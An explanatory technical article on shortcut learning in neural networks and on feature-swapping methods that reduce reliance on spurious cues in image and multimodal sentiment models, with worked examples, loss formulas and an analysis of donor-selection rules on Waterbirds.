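# Swapping Spurious Features in Latent Space to Reduce Shortcut Learning in Multimodal Models

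## Background: spurious correlations and counterfactual examples

Feature swapping is a technique for training neural networks on biased data, and one of several remedies for shortcut learning. Shortcut learning is the tendency of a network to base its predictions on a cue that happens to accompany the correct label rather than on the features that determine it. The correlation between the cue and the label is called spurious because it holds in the training data even though the cue does not determine the label. A network that relies on the cue performs well on data that resemble its training data, but fails when the correlation weakens or reverses.

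*General Debiasing for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Sun, Jing and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from sentiment analysis, the task of judging from a video clip how positive or negative the speaker feels. The paper suggests that yellow tends to make people happy and purple tends to make them sad, so a collection of clips may contain many smiles against yellow backgrounds, many frowns against purple ones, and very few of the other two pairings. A model that used only the background colour would label most of these clips correctly, even though the speaker's expression is good evidence of sentiment and the colour is not. The paper also reports similar correlations in a real dataset, MOSEI, a standard set of clips for this task, where the word "movie" goes with negative labels and a blue background with positive ones.

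Suppose the example has 1,000 clips: 475 smiles on yellow, 475 frowns on purple, 25 smiles on purple and 25 frowns on yellow. In the usual terms, from *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020), a sample is bias-aligned if a rule that uses only the spurious cue would classify it correctly, and bias-conflicting if that rule would get it wrong. Here 950 clips are bias-aligned and 50 are bias-conflicting. Only those 50 provide any training signal that favors the face over the wall.

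### Representations and their two components

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a vector, and computes its prediction from that. The vector is the input's representation, and the space of such vectors is the network's latent space. A model is multimodal if it takes in more than one kind of input. The sentiment model of Sun and colleagues takes in words, audio and video. A language model called BERT produces a vector from the words, and two recurrent networks produce vectors from the audio and the video. The model can learn a shortcut from any of these inputs.

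Vision-language models such as CLIP map images and text into a shared latent space, which lets them classify images without training on the specific task. This is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a jeep car", and the model picks the class whose text vector is closest in direction to the image's vector.

Ordinary training does not force a model to represent the smile and the yellow wall separately. Feature-swapping methods try to separate them by learning two vectors per input. The robust component is meant to carry the features that define the label, and the spurious component is meant to carry the cues that merely accompany it. The names of these components vary between papers. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced the swap in this form in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, where they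 call the components intrinsic and bias attributes.

### Why training favours the easier cue

A correlation in the data does not always do harm. Nam and colleagues showed this with a coloured version of the MNIST handwritten digits, in which 99% of the examples of each digit had that digit's own colour. A network trained to name the digit reached 50.3% accuracy on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, against 96.4% for a network trained on unbiased data. When they trained a network to name the colour instead, its accuracy was almost unaffected (99.97% against 100%). The correlation was the same in both tasks, but colour is easier to learn than shape, so only the first network was harmed. The order of learning is consistent with this explanation. The error on bias-aligned samples dropped to near zero early in training, while the error on bias-conflicting samples rose at first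 and fell only later.

"Easier" has no single definition. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) lists several from earlier work, among them the complexity of the smallest network that can learn a feature and the number of straight segments needed to separate the classes. A simplified model in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) sidesteps the question by giving each feature a strength, *s* for the spurious one and *c* for the one that defines the label. At the start of training the spurious feature grows faster exactly when

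*s* × (2α − 1) > *c*,

where α is the share of bias-aligned samples. In the collection of clips α is 0.95, so the factor in brackets is 0.9, and the wall wins the early race if its colour is more than about 1.11 times as strong a signal as the expression. At α = 0.5 the left side is zero and the wall cannot win however vivid it is. Extra training examples can change α, which is why so many remedies work by adding them.

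That condition covers only the first moments of training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a small two-layer network later in training. In their data, the label depends on whether two particular inputs differ, so neither input is informative alone, while a third input agrees with the label most of the time. Standard training picks up the third input first, and exponentially fast. Once the network classifies the bias-aligned samples with a comfortable margin, they contribute little to further updates, and the true signal stays suppressed. Accuracy tends to 100% on bias-aligned samples and to 0% on bias-conflicting ones, with about as much data as would be enough to learn the true rule without the shortcut. The proof requires the share of bias-conflicting samples to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs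 grows. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, which suggests a milder outcome in which the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut.

More data of the same kind could help a model learn the expression rule instead of the colour rule. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats a learner as seeking the shortest total description of its data. A rule takes *L* bits to write down, plus an average of *D* extra bits per sample to encode the labels it predicts imperfectly, so the total for *N* samples is *L* + *N* × *D*. The colour rule has a smaller *L* but a larger *D*, so the expression rule gives the shorter total once *N* exceeds the difference in *L* divided by the difference in *D*. As an invented example, suppose the expression rule predicts perfectly and takes 2,000 more bits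 to write down. The learner would then switch to it at about 7,000 clips if 95% are bias-aligned, and at about 44,000 if 99.5% are.

In experiments with coloured digits, the dataset sizes at which real networks switched cues correlated strongly with the predicted sizes (0.976). Marty and colleagues also added watermarks that were hard to learn but predicted the label better than the digit did. With enough data, the networks switched from the digit to the watermarks. More data therefore reduces reliance on simple shortcuts but can increase reliance on complex ones.

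### Measuring reliance on a shortcut

Average accuracy is the share of all test samples that a model gets right. On a test set with the same make-up as the 1,000 clips, the colour rule scores 95%. To reveal the failures hidden by this average, an evaluator can split the test set into groups, one for every combination of label and spurious cue, and report the lowest accuracy among them, called worst-group accuracy. The colour rule scores 100% on two groups and 0% on the other two, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. An out-of-distribution test is a related check that uses a test set where the training data's spurious correlations are weaker, absent or reversed. On a test set with 250 clips of each pairing, the colour rule's average accuracy falls to 50%.

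The most widely used image benchmark of this sort is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasting cut-out photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto scenes of water or land. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background, and only 56 images show a waterbird on land. In the test images, each kind appears equally often on both backgrounds.

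Sagawa and colleagues measured 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy with ordinary training. Their average weights each group by its share of the skewed training data, so the rare groups barely affect it. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) also used ordinary training on the same type of network, stopping when accuracy on a balanced validation set was highest, and got 74.9% on the worst group. This 15-point gap between two runs of ordinary training is a good reason to compare methods within a paper rather than across papers.

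### Current models

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) examined whether training on billions of captioned pictures stops very large models from relying on spurious cues. In July 2026, the researchers tested 194 publicly available vision-language models on zero-shot classification. The models came from 16 families, had 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, and were trained on 24 different datasets. The researchers used ImageNet to measure general recognition, and CelebA and UrbanCars to measure bias. In CelebA the label is hair colour and the spurious cue is gender. In UrbanCars the label is the type of car, and the two spurious cues are the background and an object beside the car, such as a traffic light or a cow.

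The table gives rank correlations. A value of 1 would mean that more parameters (or more data) always go with better results, and 0 would mean that there is no relation.

| | ImageNet, average accuracy | CelebA, worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Models differ in many ways at once, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. Moving to a larger model raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points on average and lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 4.2 points. The effect of size on UrbanCars is better described as unreliable than as harmful, because worst-group accuracy rose in 12 of the 26 comparisons and fell in 13. Some of the changes were large. In one series, accuracy went from 82.4% to 34.4% to 50.4% as the models grew.

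Improving the data seems more effective. Models trained on a filtered dataset of about two billion pairs averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. The researchers attribute the whole gap to filtering. That seems too strong because the two averages cover different sets of models, although comparisons with matched architectures also tend to favor filtering. The study excludes proprietary models and any model above 3.6 billion parameters, so it doesn't show what happens at the largest scales.

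On Waterbirds itself, Roder and Schweighofer tested two such models in June 2026, again zero-shot. A large open version of CLIP reached 31.5% accuracy on the worst group and 60.0% on average. Qwen3-VL, a newer model that reasons in text before it answers, reached 70.6% on the worst group and 86.5% on average. Its prompt told it to ignore the background, and its performance dropped significantly without that instruction. Both worst-group scores are below the 74.9% achieved by plain training on the biased images. CLIP's low score may be partly due to wording, because it compared each picture with the class names and "waterbird" contains "water". Sarridis and colleagues avoided this problem by naming subtypes of car. CLIP also did much better on a benchmark of dog breeds in unusual places, where its worst-group accuracy never fell below 79.6%, so its weakness depends heavily on which classes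 and backgrounds are paired.

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) used an image editor to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes into 20 kinds of scene each. The accuracy of a smaller CLIP model fell by about 24 points on average, though it barely changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. But when they traced the model's ordinary errors on ImageNet to regions of the picture, the background accounted for only 9.1% of them, while confusion between similar-looking categories accounted for 46.6%. Background shortcuts are a serious problem when the background changes, but they cause only a small share of these models' everyday errors, so fixing them is unlikely to improve average accuracy on familiar data much.

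### Counterfactual examples

Lee and colleagues found, again with coloured digits, that a variety of bias-conflicting samples helped a model more than frequent repetition of a few. They drew these samples from a pool that made up either 1% or 5% of the dataset, and varied how many went into each training batch. Filling half of every batch from the smaller pool gave 67.2% accuracy on unbiased test images, while drawing just 1% of each batch from the larger pool gave 78.0%. Repetition helped less because a network can memorise a handful of exceptions, so showing a model the 25 purple smiles more often would teach it only those 25 faces.

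Counterfactual augmentation supplies the variety by making new examples. It changes one factor of an existing example and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. For instance, it can move a smile from a yellow wall to a purple one and keep the positive label. Doing this to the 475 smiles on yellow produces bias-conflicting samples with the same variety of faces and poses.

One approach, image-space augmentation, edits or generates the images themselves. Roder and Schweighofer's AutoBackSwap, for example, pastes the foreground of one image onto the background of another. In medical images, the cue can be less visible. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) describes a set of chest X-rays sampled so that pleural effusion, a lung condition, was strongly correlated with the patient's sex. Adding synthetic X-rays from generative models improved a classifier's performance on an unbiased test set. Image-space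 augmentation is appealing because a person can inspect the resulting images, but someone has to know which cue to change and have a tool that can change it. A tool that edits image backgrounds can't change a word like "movie" or a tone of voice.

The other approach is to change the representation instead of the clip. Feature swapping combines the robust component of one clip's representation with the spurious component of another's, so the network trains on a smile combined with purple without anyone producing such a video. The same operation applies to vectors from text, sound or pictures, and nobody needs to name the cue beforehand. However, the method depends on the two components containing the features they are meant to contain, and people cannot check a vector by eye as they can a picture.

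## The swap procedure, step by step

Lee and colleagues designed feature swapping for image classification, and Sun and colleagues adapted it to clips with words, sound and video. Both methods train a network with two branches, one that relies on easy cues and one that learns to do without them. They then swap part of the representation between samples.

### Two encoders and two heads

An encoder is the part of a network that turns an input into a vector. Lee and colleagues pass each image through two encoders. One produces the robust component, *r*, and the other the spurious component, *b*. The method then joins these end to end into one vector, [*r*; *b*], which has 32 numbers for images of coloured digits and 1,024 for photographs of faces.

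Two classifier heads, the robust head and the bias head, each take the whole joined vector as input. Each head uses a single linear layer to compute a weighted sum of the vector's numbers for every possible label, then converts the sums into probabilities. The robust head and the encoder for *r* form one branch, and the bias head and the encoder for *b* form the other. On an ordinary sample, both heads have the same target label.

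A network learns by backpropagation, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error (the gradient) and adjusts the parameter to reduce that error. Lee and colleagues block part of this process so that the encoder for *r* learns only from the robust head's error, and the encoder for *b* only from the bias head's.

The robust head can still use *b* even with the gradient blocked. If *b* carries the colour of the wall, the head can put a large weight on those numbers and get 95% of the clips right. The loss functions and the swap have to discourage this. At test time, the robust head makes the final prediction from the full vector, including the image's own spurious component, so the method succeeds only if the head has learned to ignore *b*.

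### A loss that favours easy cues

The two branches have the same task, so any difference between them must come from their training. Ordinary classifiers minimise cross-entropy, which is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct label. With this loss, the samples the model gets wrong have the most influence on training. That would be unhelpful in the bias branch, because the bias-conflicting samples would push it towards the real features.

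The bias branch therefore uses generalized cross-entropy (GCE):

GCE = (1 − *p*^*q*) / *q*

The constant *q* lies between 0 and 1. As *q* approaches 0, the formula approaches cross-entropy, and at *q* = 1 it becomes 1 − *p*, which is proportional to the mean absolute error. The gradient of GCE is the gradient of cross-entropy multiplied by *p*^*q*, so samples the model gets wrong lose most of their influence, while those it already gets right lose little.

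The table shows the effect at *q* = 0.7, the value Nam and colleagues used. "Push" means the size of the gradient on the head's score for the correct label. For cross-entropy, this is 1 − *p*.

| Probability of the correct label | Push under cross-entropy | Factor *p*^0.7 | Push under GCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Suppose that the bias head gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on each of the 950 bias-aligned clips and 0.1 on each of the 50 bias-conflicting ones. The bias-conflicting clips then supply about 32% of the total gradient magnitude under cross-entropy, but about 9% under GCE. As the branch comes to rely more on the wall, the probability it gives the correct label on these clips falls towards 0.01, which reduces their influence further and strengthens the reliance.

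Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) originally introduced GCE, in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, to stop networks from memorising training examples with wrong labels. Such examples conflict with what the network has learned from the rest of the data, so reducing their influence makes training more robust. In the bias branch, GCE reduces the influence of a smile against a purple wall in the same way, as if the example were mislabelled.

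Zhang and Sabuncu kept *q* below 1 because training with the mean absolute error is too slow. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, test accuracy with that loss never exceeded 38.29% in 2,000 passes through the data, while cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven.

Nam and colleagues showed how much the choice of loss matters. Their method trains two separate networks, one biased and one debiased, and uses the biased network's errors to decide which samples the debiased one should concentrate on. On coloured digits with 1% bias-conflicting samples, the debiased network reached 74.0% accuracy on unbiased test images when the biased network used GCE. When the biased network used plain cross-entropy, accuracy was 49.9%, no better than ordinary training. The biased network trained with cross-entropy had partly learned the digits as well as the colours, so its errors did not reliably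 identify the samples that broke the correlation.

### Weighting the samples

The robust branch uses ordinary cross-entropy (CE), but multiplies each sample's loss by a weight that Lee and colleagues took from Nam and colleagues:

*W* = CE of bias head / (CE of robust head + CE of bias head)

The weight *W* is high when the bias head does badly on a sample compared with the robust head. For example, if the bias head gives the correct label for a smile on a yellow wall a probability of 0.9 and the robust head gives it 0.6, the losses are 0.105 and 0.511, so *W* = 0.105 / 0.616, or about 0.17. If the probabilities for a smile on a purple wall are 0.1 and 0.4, the losses are 2.303 and 0.916, and *W* is about 0.72. The bias-conflicting purple-wall clip gets roughly four times the weight of the bias-aligned yellow-wall clip, although the network receives no labels for which clips are bias-aligned.

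At the start of training, the two heads have similar losses on each sample, so every sample has a weight near 0.5. The weights move apart only as the bias branch learns the shortcut. Because losses also fluctuate between steps, Nam and colleagues calculated the weight from a moving average of each sample's loss.

*W* measures only whether a sample is hard for the bias head, and a wrong label can also make it hard. GCE keeps the bias head from memorising a mislabelled clip, but the robust head may eventually memorise it, and the clip's weight would then approach 1. The weighting can therefore emphasise label errors as well as useful exceptions when training the robust branch.

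### The swap and its two labels

Weighting makes the 50 bias-conflicting clips count for more but adds no new faces. The swap adds them by using the robust components of the other 950 clips. Networks train on small random groups of samples called batches, which had 256 images each in the experiments with coloured digits. Lee and colleagues randomly reorder the spurious components within each batch and join each robust component to the spurious component now in its position. The sample that keeps its robust component is the recipient, and the sample that supplies the spurious component, *b′*, is the donor. They pick donors without using their labels, which affects how much of the correlation the swap removes.

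The new vector [*r*; *b′*] has two labels. The robust head has to predict the recipient's label, *y*, and the bias head has to predict the donor's label, *y′*. If the vector combines a smile from a positive clip with a purple wall from a negative clip, the robust head should predict "positive" and the bias head "negative".

Training on these labels discourages each head from using the other branch's component. A robust head that relies on the wall will classify the new vector as negative and incur a large loss, and training will then reduce the head's weight on *b*. A bias head that relies on the smile will make the same kind of error. Without the swap, *r* and *b* always come from the same image, so using both adds little to either head's loss.

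The full loss has a part for the original vectors and a part for the swapped ones:

Original loss = *W* × CE(robust head on [*r*; *b*], *y*) + λ₁ × GCE(bias head on [*r*; *b*], *y*)

Swap loss = *W* × CE(robust head on [*r*; *b′*], *y*) + λ₂ × GCE(bias head on [*r*; *b′*], *y′*)

Total loss = original loss + λ₃ × swap loss

The constants λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ were 10, 10 and 1 for coloured digits, and 2, 2 and 0.1 for faces. Only λ₃ is likely to have made much difference. Because of the blocked gradients, λ₁ and λ₂ affect only the bias branch, and Lee and colleagues set them equal in every experiment, so they multiply that branch's whole loss by a constant. The optimiser, Adam, divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, which mostly cancels out a constant factor.

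The swap loss uses the weight *W* calculated for the recipient's original vector. A smile originally paired with a yellow wall therefore keeps its low weight of 0.17 when it is paired with a purple one, even though the new combination is the kind the data lack. The number of new combinations makes up for their low weights. The 1,000 clips have equal numbers of yellow and purple walls, so about 475 of the 950 bias-aligned recipients will get the opposite colour. If every clip had the weights in the example above, those 475 would have a combined weight of about 81, compared with about 36 for the 50 original exceptions. With λ₃ at 0.1, as for faces, the 81 would shrink to about 8.

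Many other methods that split a latent space also penalise the network for dependence between the two parts. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes this combination as typical, and lists mutual information and distance correlation among the measures of dependence. Lee and colleagues use no such penalty. They rely on the different losses, the blocked gradients and the swap. They write in an appendix that these guarantee separate components, but "encourage" would be more accurate, since they give no proof and acknowledge elsewhere that complete separation remains difficult.

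### When to start swapping

Early in training, *r* and *b* each contain information about both the expression and the wall. A swap at that stage could combine the recipient's smile with a spurious component that still contains much of the donor's frown, and then train the robust head to predict "positive". Lee and colleagues expected such vectors to act as noise, so they trained without swaps for the first 10,000 batches, or about 47 passes through the coloured digits and 33 through the faces.

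They tested this choice on three datasets. Corrupted CIFAR-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of object, and most photographs of a given kind share one distortion, such as frost or blur. BFFHQ contains photographs of faces, with age as the label and gender as the spurious cue. The share of bias-conflicting samples was 1% for the first two datasets in the table and 0.5% for BFFHQ. The table gives accuracy on unbiased test images for the first two and on bias-conflicting images for BFFHQ.

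| | Coloured digits | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two branches, no swap | 74.0% | 27.7% | 59.4% |
| Swap from the start | 72.3% | 32.8% | 61.3% |
| Swap after 10,000 batches | 81.7% | 52.3% | 63.9% |

Delayed swapping did best on all three datasets. Lee and colleagues also say that swapping from the start makes performance worse, but the evidence for this is weak. Performance dropped only on the digits, by 1.7 points, which is less than the variation between runs. On the other two datasets, swapping from the start was better than not swapping.

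The size of the benefit on Corrupted CIFAR-10 is also uncertain, because the paper's main results give 36.5% for the full method at the same level of bias, not 52.3%. If the lower number is right, the delay added about 4 points, not 20.

### Extending the method to text, audio and video

Sun and colleagues call their version GEAR, short for General Debiasing Framework. It has to handle three input modalities, each of which can contain its own shortcut. It also has to handle labels that are continuous scores, from −3 (strongly negative) to 3 (strongly positive), whereas cross-entropy works only with separate classes.

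GEAR has six encoders, one robust and one spurious for each of three modalities. The audio and video encoders take a sequence of measurements extracted from the recording. Each encoder outputs 32 numbers. Within each modality, GEAR joins the robust and spurious outputs into a vector of 64 numbers and passes it to two further layers. One layer outputs 32 refined robust features, and the other outputs 32 refined spurious features. As in the image method, both layers take the whole joined vector, and each branch's loss updates only that branch's parameters.

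#### The loss for the bias branches

Each modality's bias branch predicts the sentiment score from its spurious features alone. In place of GCE, Sun and colleagues use a loss that they call generalized mean absolute error (GMAE). If *e* is the absolute difference between the prediction and the label, then

GMAE = 2*e* − 2 ln(1 + exp(*e*))

The ordinary absolute error has the same gradient however wrong the prediction is. GMAE multiplies that gradient by 2 / (1 + exp(*e*)), where *e* is the error. The factor is 1 when the error is 0, 0.54 when it is 1, and 0.09 when it is 3. A clip whose sentiment is three points away from what the shortcut predicts therefore has less than a tenth of the influence it would have under the absolute error.

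The loss is also bounded, rising from about −1.39 for a perfect prediction towards 0 for a completely wrong one, so the bias branch can misclassify a few clips without raising its total loss much. GCE is bounded too, with an upper limit of 1/*q*.

#### The weight for the robust branches

GEAR next estimates how biased each clip is from the errors of the three bias branches. A small error means the spurious features were enough to predict the label. Sun and colleagues propose combining the three errors by taking either the smallest or the average. The bias score is 1 divided by the result.

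They multiply this score by the error of the model's main prediction to get a quantity *P*, and then divide the clip's main loss by *P* + 1. They call this inverse probability weighting, after a statistical technique that gives a sample less influence the more probable it was. *P* is not really a probability, however, because it can be greater than 1. The paper defines it only up to a constant factor. If that constant is 1, the weight simplifies to

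weight = bias error / (bias error + main error)

This is the same formula as *W*, with absolute errors instead of cross-entropies, so GEAR weights its samples in much the same way as the image method.

Using the average error of the bias branches instead of the smallest can change the weight considerably. Suppose the bias branches have errors of 1.5 for text, 0.9 for audio and 0.3 for video, and the main prediction has an error of 0.6. With the smallest error, the weight is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6), or about 0.33. With the average error, 0.9, the weight is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 0.6.

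Using the smallest error makes sense if a shortcut in a single modality is enough to mislead the model. But any one of the three predictions may land close to the label by chance, and the clip then loses most of its weight. The average is less sensitive to chance, but large errors in two modalities can hide a strong shortcut in the third.

#### Combining the modalities and swapping

The main prediction uses only the refined robust features. GEAR combines the three vectors by self-attention, which replaces each modality's vector with a weighted mixture of all three. It uses four sets of mixing weights in parallel and calculates them from the vectors, so tone of voice, for example, can affect how much the words contribute. GEAR then joins the three resulting vectors into one with 96 numbers, and a linear layer turns this into a sentiment score.

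GEAR performs the swap separately within each modality, replacing each spurious component with one from a randomly selected clip in the same batch, again regardless of that clip's label. Sun and colleagues index the donor's label separately for each modality, which would allow a clip to get its wall from one donor and its background noise from another. The swapped vectors go through the same layers as the originals. The main prediction has to match the recipient's score, and each bias branch the score of its donor. The recipient keeps its original weight, as in the image method.

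The total loss again adds the two parts:

Total loss = weighted main loss + λ × GMAE + β × (weighted main loss after swap + λ × GMAE after swap)

Sun and colleagues set β to 0.3, which gave the swapped vectors 0.3 times the weight of the originals. They set λ to 10 for MOSEI and to 18 for MOSI, a smaller dataset of the same kind. GEAR also delays the swap, but its delay is set in passes through the data. Swapping began at pass 8 for MOSEI and pass 11 for MOSI, with batches of 32 clips.

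### A batch of four videos

An invented batch of four clips shows what the swap does to the video component. Clips A, B and C follow the correlation between expression and wall colour, and clip D breaks it.

| Clip | Expression | Wall | Sentiment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | smile | yellow | +2.0 |
| B | frown | purple | −1.5 |
| C | smile | yellow | +1.0 |
| D | frown | yellow | −2.0 |

Suppose that the random draw gives A the wall from B, B the wall from D, C the wall from A, and D the wall from C. The network then trains on the four original pairs and on these four new ones:

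| Recipient | Donor | New pair | Target for main prediction | Target for bias branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | smile, purple | +2.0 | −1.5 |
| B | D | frown, yellow | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| C | A | smile, yellow | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| D | C | frown, yellow | −2.0 | +1.0 |

Lee and colleagues designed the swap for the case in the first row. A smile now appears with a purple wall, but the target for the main prediction is still +2.0. If the robust branch associates purple with sadness, its prediction will be too low. The gradient from that error updates the encoder that processed A's face, while the bias branch's error updates the encoder that processed B's wall.

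In the second row, B's frown is paired with a yellow wall, another rare combination. The target for the bias branch is −2.0 because the wall came from D, a negative clip. This target contradicts the shortcut the branch is supposed to learn. If the branch predicts +1.0 from the yellow wall, its error is 3 and GMAE multiplies the gradient by only 0.09, so this one exception barely weakens the shortcut.

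D keeps the high weight it received as an exception. The video bias branch makes the same prediction of +1.0 from D's own yellow wall, which is wrong by 3. If the other two bias branches are also wrong by 3 and the main prediction is wrong by 1, D's weight is 0.75 on both its original pair and its new one. A's new pair is just as unusual, but it keeps the lower weight A had as a typical clip.

The swap adds almost nothing for C because its donor, A, is also a positive clip with a yellow wall. The new pair still combines a smile with a yellow wall, perhaps in a different shade or with different furniture, so the link between yellow and positive sentiment is as strong as before.

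## What the choice of donor does to the correlation

In the batch of four clips, a donor with a different label broke the correlation for clip A, while a donor with the same label left it intact for clip C. The rule for choosing donors therefore determines how much of the correlation remains across a whole training set. The derivation below calculates this for three rules. It is original to this reference and assumes perfect separation, meaning that *r* holds everything that defines the label and nothing else, while *b* holds only the cues that accompany the label.

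### Three rules for choosing a donor

Let p(*y*, *r*, *b*) be the frequency of each combination of label, robust component and spurious component in the training data. In a swap, *y* and *r* both come from the recipient, so the relationship between them doesn't change, and the rule for choosing a donor affects only where *b* comes from.

A same-label swap picks a random donor from the samples that share the recipient's label. The donor's *b* then follows p(*b* | *y*), the distribution of spurious components within that class, and the swapped data follow

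p(*y*, *r*) × p(*b* | *y*) = p(*y*) × p(*r* | *y*) × p(*b* | *y*)

After the swap, *r* and *b* are independent within each class. If the broadest smiles among the positive clips all came from one studio with a bright yellow wall, the swap removes the link between smile and wall. It does not change the link between *b* and *y*, because p(*b* | *y*) is the same as in the original data.

Bayes' rule shows what this means for a classifier. With two classes, 1 and 0, the best possible classifier for the swapped data adds up the evidence as

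log odds = ln [p(*y*=1) / p(*y*=0)] + ln [p(*r* | 1) / p(*r* | 0)] + ln [p(*b* | 1) / p(*b* | 0)]

The term for *b* is as large as before the swap, so the best classifier still uses the wall whenever the face doesn't fully determine the label. Where the face determines the label, the wall adds no information, but that is also true of the original data, and networks trained on it still rely on the wall because it is easier to learn.

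An any-label swap picks the donor from all samples. Its *b* follows the overall distribution p(*b*), and the swapped data follow

p(*y*, *r*) × p(*b*)

Now *b* is independent of both the label and the robust component *r*, so the term for *b* disappears from the log odds and the best classifier uses only *r*.

*CROCODILE* (2024), a method for training image classifiers, derives the same rule from causal inference. It treats the spurious features as a confounder and applies a backdoor adjustment, which averages over the confounder's values, weighting each by how common it is overall rather than alongside each cause. Shuffling the spurious features within a batch approximates that average.

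The remaining rule picks a donor with the recipient's label but a different value of some known attribute, such as land instead of water. Let *a* be that attribute, coded 0 or 1. The swap turns *a* into 1 − *a*, so an equal mix of original and swapped samples follows

½ p(*y*, *r*, *a*) + ½ p(*y*, *r*, 1 − *a*) = ½ p(*y*, *r*)

Every recipient appears once with each value, which makes the attribute useless for predicting the label. An attribute with *k* values needs *k* − 1 swapped versions of each original, one for each other value. This rule requires attribute labels. It also requires bias-conflicting samples in every class, because they are the only possible donors for the rare pairings.

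### The three rules on Waterbirds

The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 on water, and 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 on water. The table shows how each rule would change these counts on average. The last column is Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang et al., 2022) used it to compare the strength of spurious correlations across datasets.

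| Training data | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.0% | 5.0% | 0.87 |
| Same-label swaps | 95.0% | 5.0% | 0.87 |
| Any-label swaps | 74.1% | 74.1% | 0 |
| Any-label swaps and originals, equal mix | 84.6% | 39.6% | 0.43 |
| Attribute-changing swaps and originals, equal mix | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |

Any-label swapping gives 74.1% of each kind of bird a land background, because 74.1% of all the backgrounds show land. That imbalance is harmless because it is the same for both kinds.

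Suppose a blurred photograph shows a bird on land whose shape is ten times as common among waterbirds as among landbirds. Landbirds are about 3.3 times as numerous, so the shape alone gives a 75% probability of a waterbird. The best classifier for any-label swaps also gives 75%. The best classifier for same-label swaps gives 14%, because it also counts the land background, which is 19 times as common among landbirds as among waterbirds. The best classifier for an equal mix of any-label swaps and originals gives 59%.

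The equal mix matters because Lee and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both train on the originals as well as the swapped vectors. If the swapped vectors have weight *w* relative to the originals, Cramér's V falls to 1/(1 + *w*) of its original value. On the Waterbirds counts, V would be 0.43 at the weight used for the coloured digits (1), 0.67 at the weight used for Sun and colleagues' clips (0.3), and 0.79 at the weight used for the faces (0.1). At a weight of 0.1, the swap itself removes only about 9% of the correlation. Both methods also give bias-conflicting samples more weight, which lowers the correlation further.

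The same calculation applies to whether easy features are learned faster than hard ones early in training. Of the 1,000 clips, 95% are bias-aligned. Same-label swaps keep that share at 95%, while an equal mix of any-label swaps and originals lowers it to 72.5%. In the simplified model described earlier, wall colour would be learned faster than expression at 72.5% only if its signal were more than about 2.2 times as strong, compared with 1.11 times at 95%.

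#### The 56 waterbirds on land

The attribute-changing rule gives the best balance in the table, but its 50% for waterbirds depends on only 56 images. All 1,057 waterbirds on water need a land background from another waterbird, and only those 56 images can supply one, so each background would appear in about 19 swapped samples per pass through the data. Balancing land against water does not balance finer details of the scene, so a network could memorise those particular scenes as a sign of waterbirds and still treat every other land scene as a sign of landbirds.

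Without those 56 images, no same-label rule could put a waterbird on land. An any-label rule still could, because landbirds would supply the land backgrounds, and about 73.8% of each kind of bird would end up on land. Roder and Schweighofer, who swap backgrounds between pictures, pick the donor's class at random before picking the donor. With the 56 images included, this rule would put 50.0% of each kind on land without any attribute labels.

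#### What same-label swaps can still do

Same-label swapping leaves the number of bias-conflicting pairs unchanged but changes which birds are in them. In each pass, about 56 waterbirds would get a land background, a different 56 each time. Over a long training run, nearly all of the 1,113 waterbirds would appear on land at least once.

That variety could help. When Lee and colleagues kept bias-conflicting digits at 1% of each batch, drawing them from a more varied pool raised accuracy from 49.9% to 78.0%. A same-label swap provides some of that variety, though it adds no new backgrounds.

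Same-label donors are also safer when separation is imperfect, because any label information that leaks into *b* at least agrees with the recipient's label.

### Adding a consistency penalty

A consistency penalty can make same-label swaps more effective. It is an extra loss that grows with the difference between the network's predictions for the original vector [*r*; *b*] and the swapped vector [*r*; *b′*]. Both vectors contain the same robust component, so a network that ignores the spurious component makes the same prediction for both. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) describes the aim as a counterfactual-invariant representation, one that gives the same output for every value the spurious feature could have taken.

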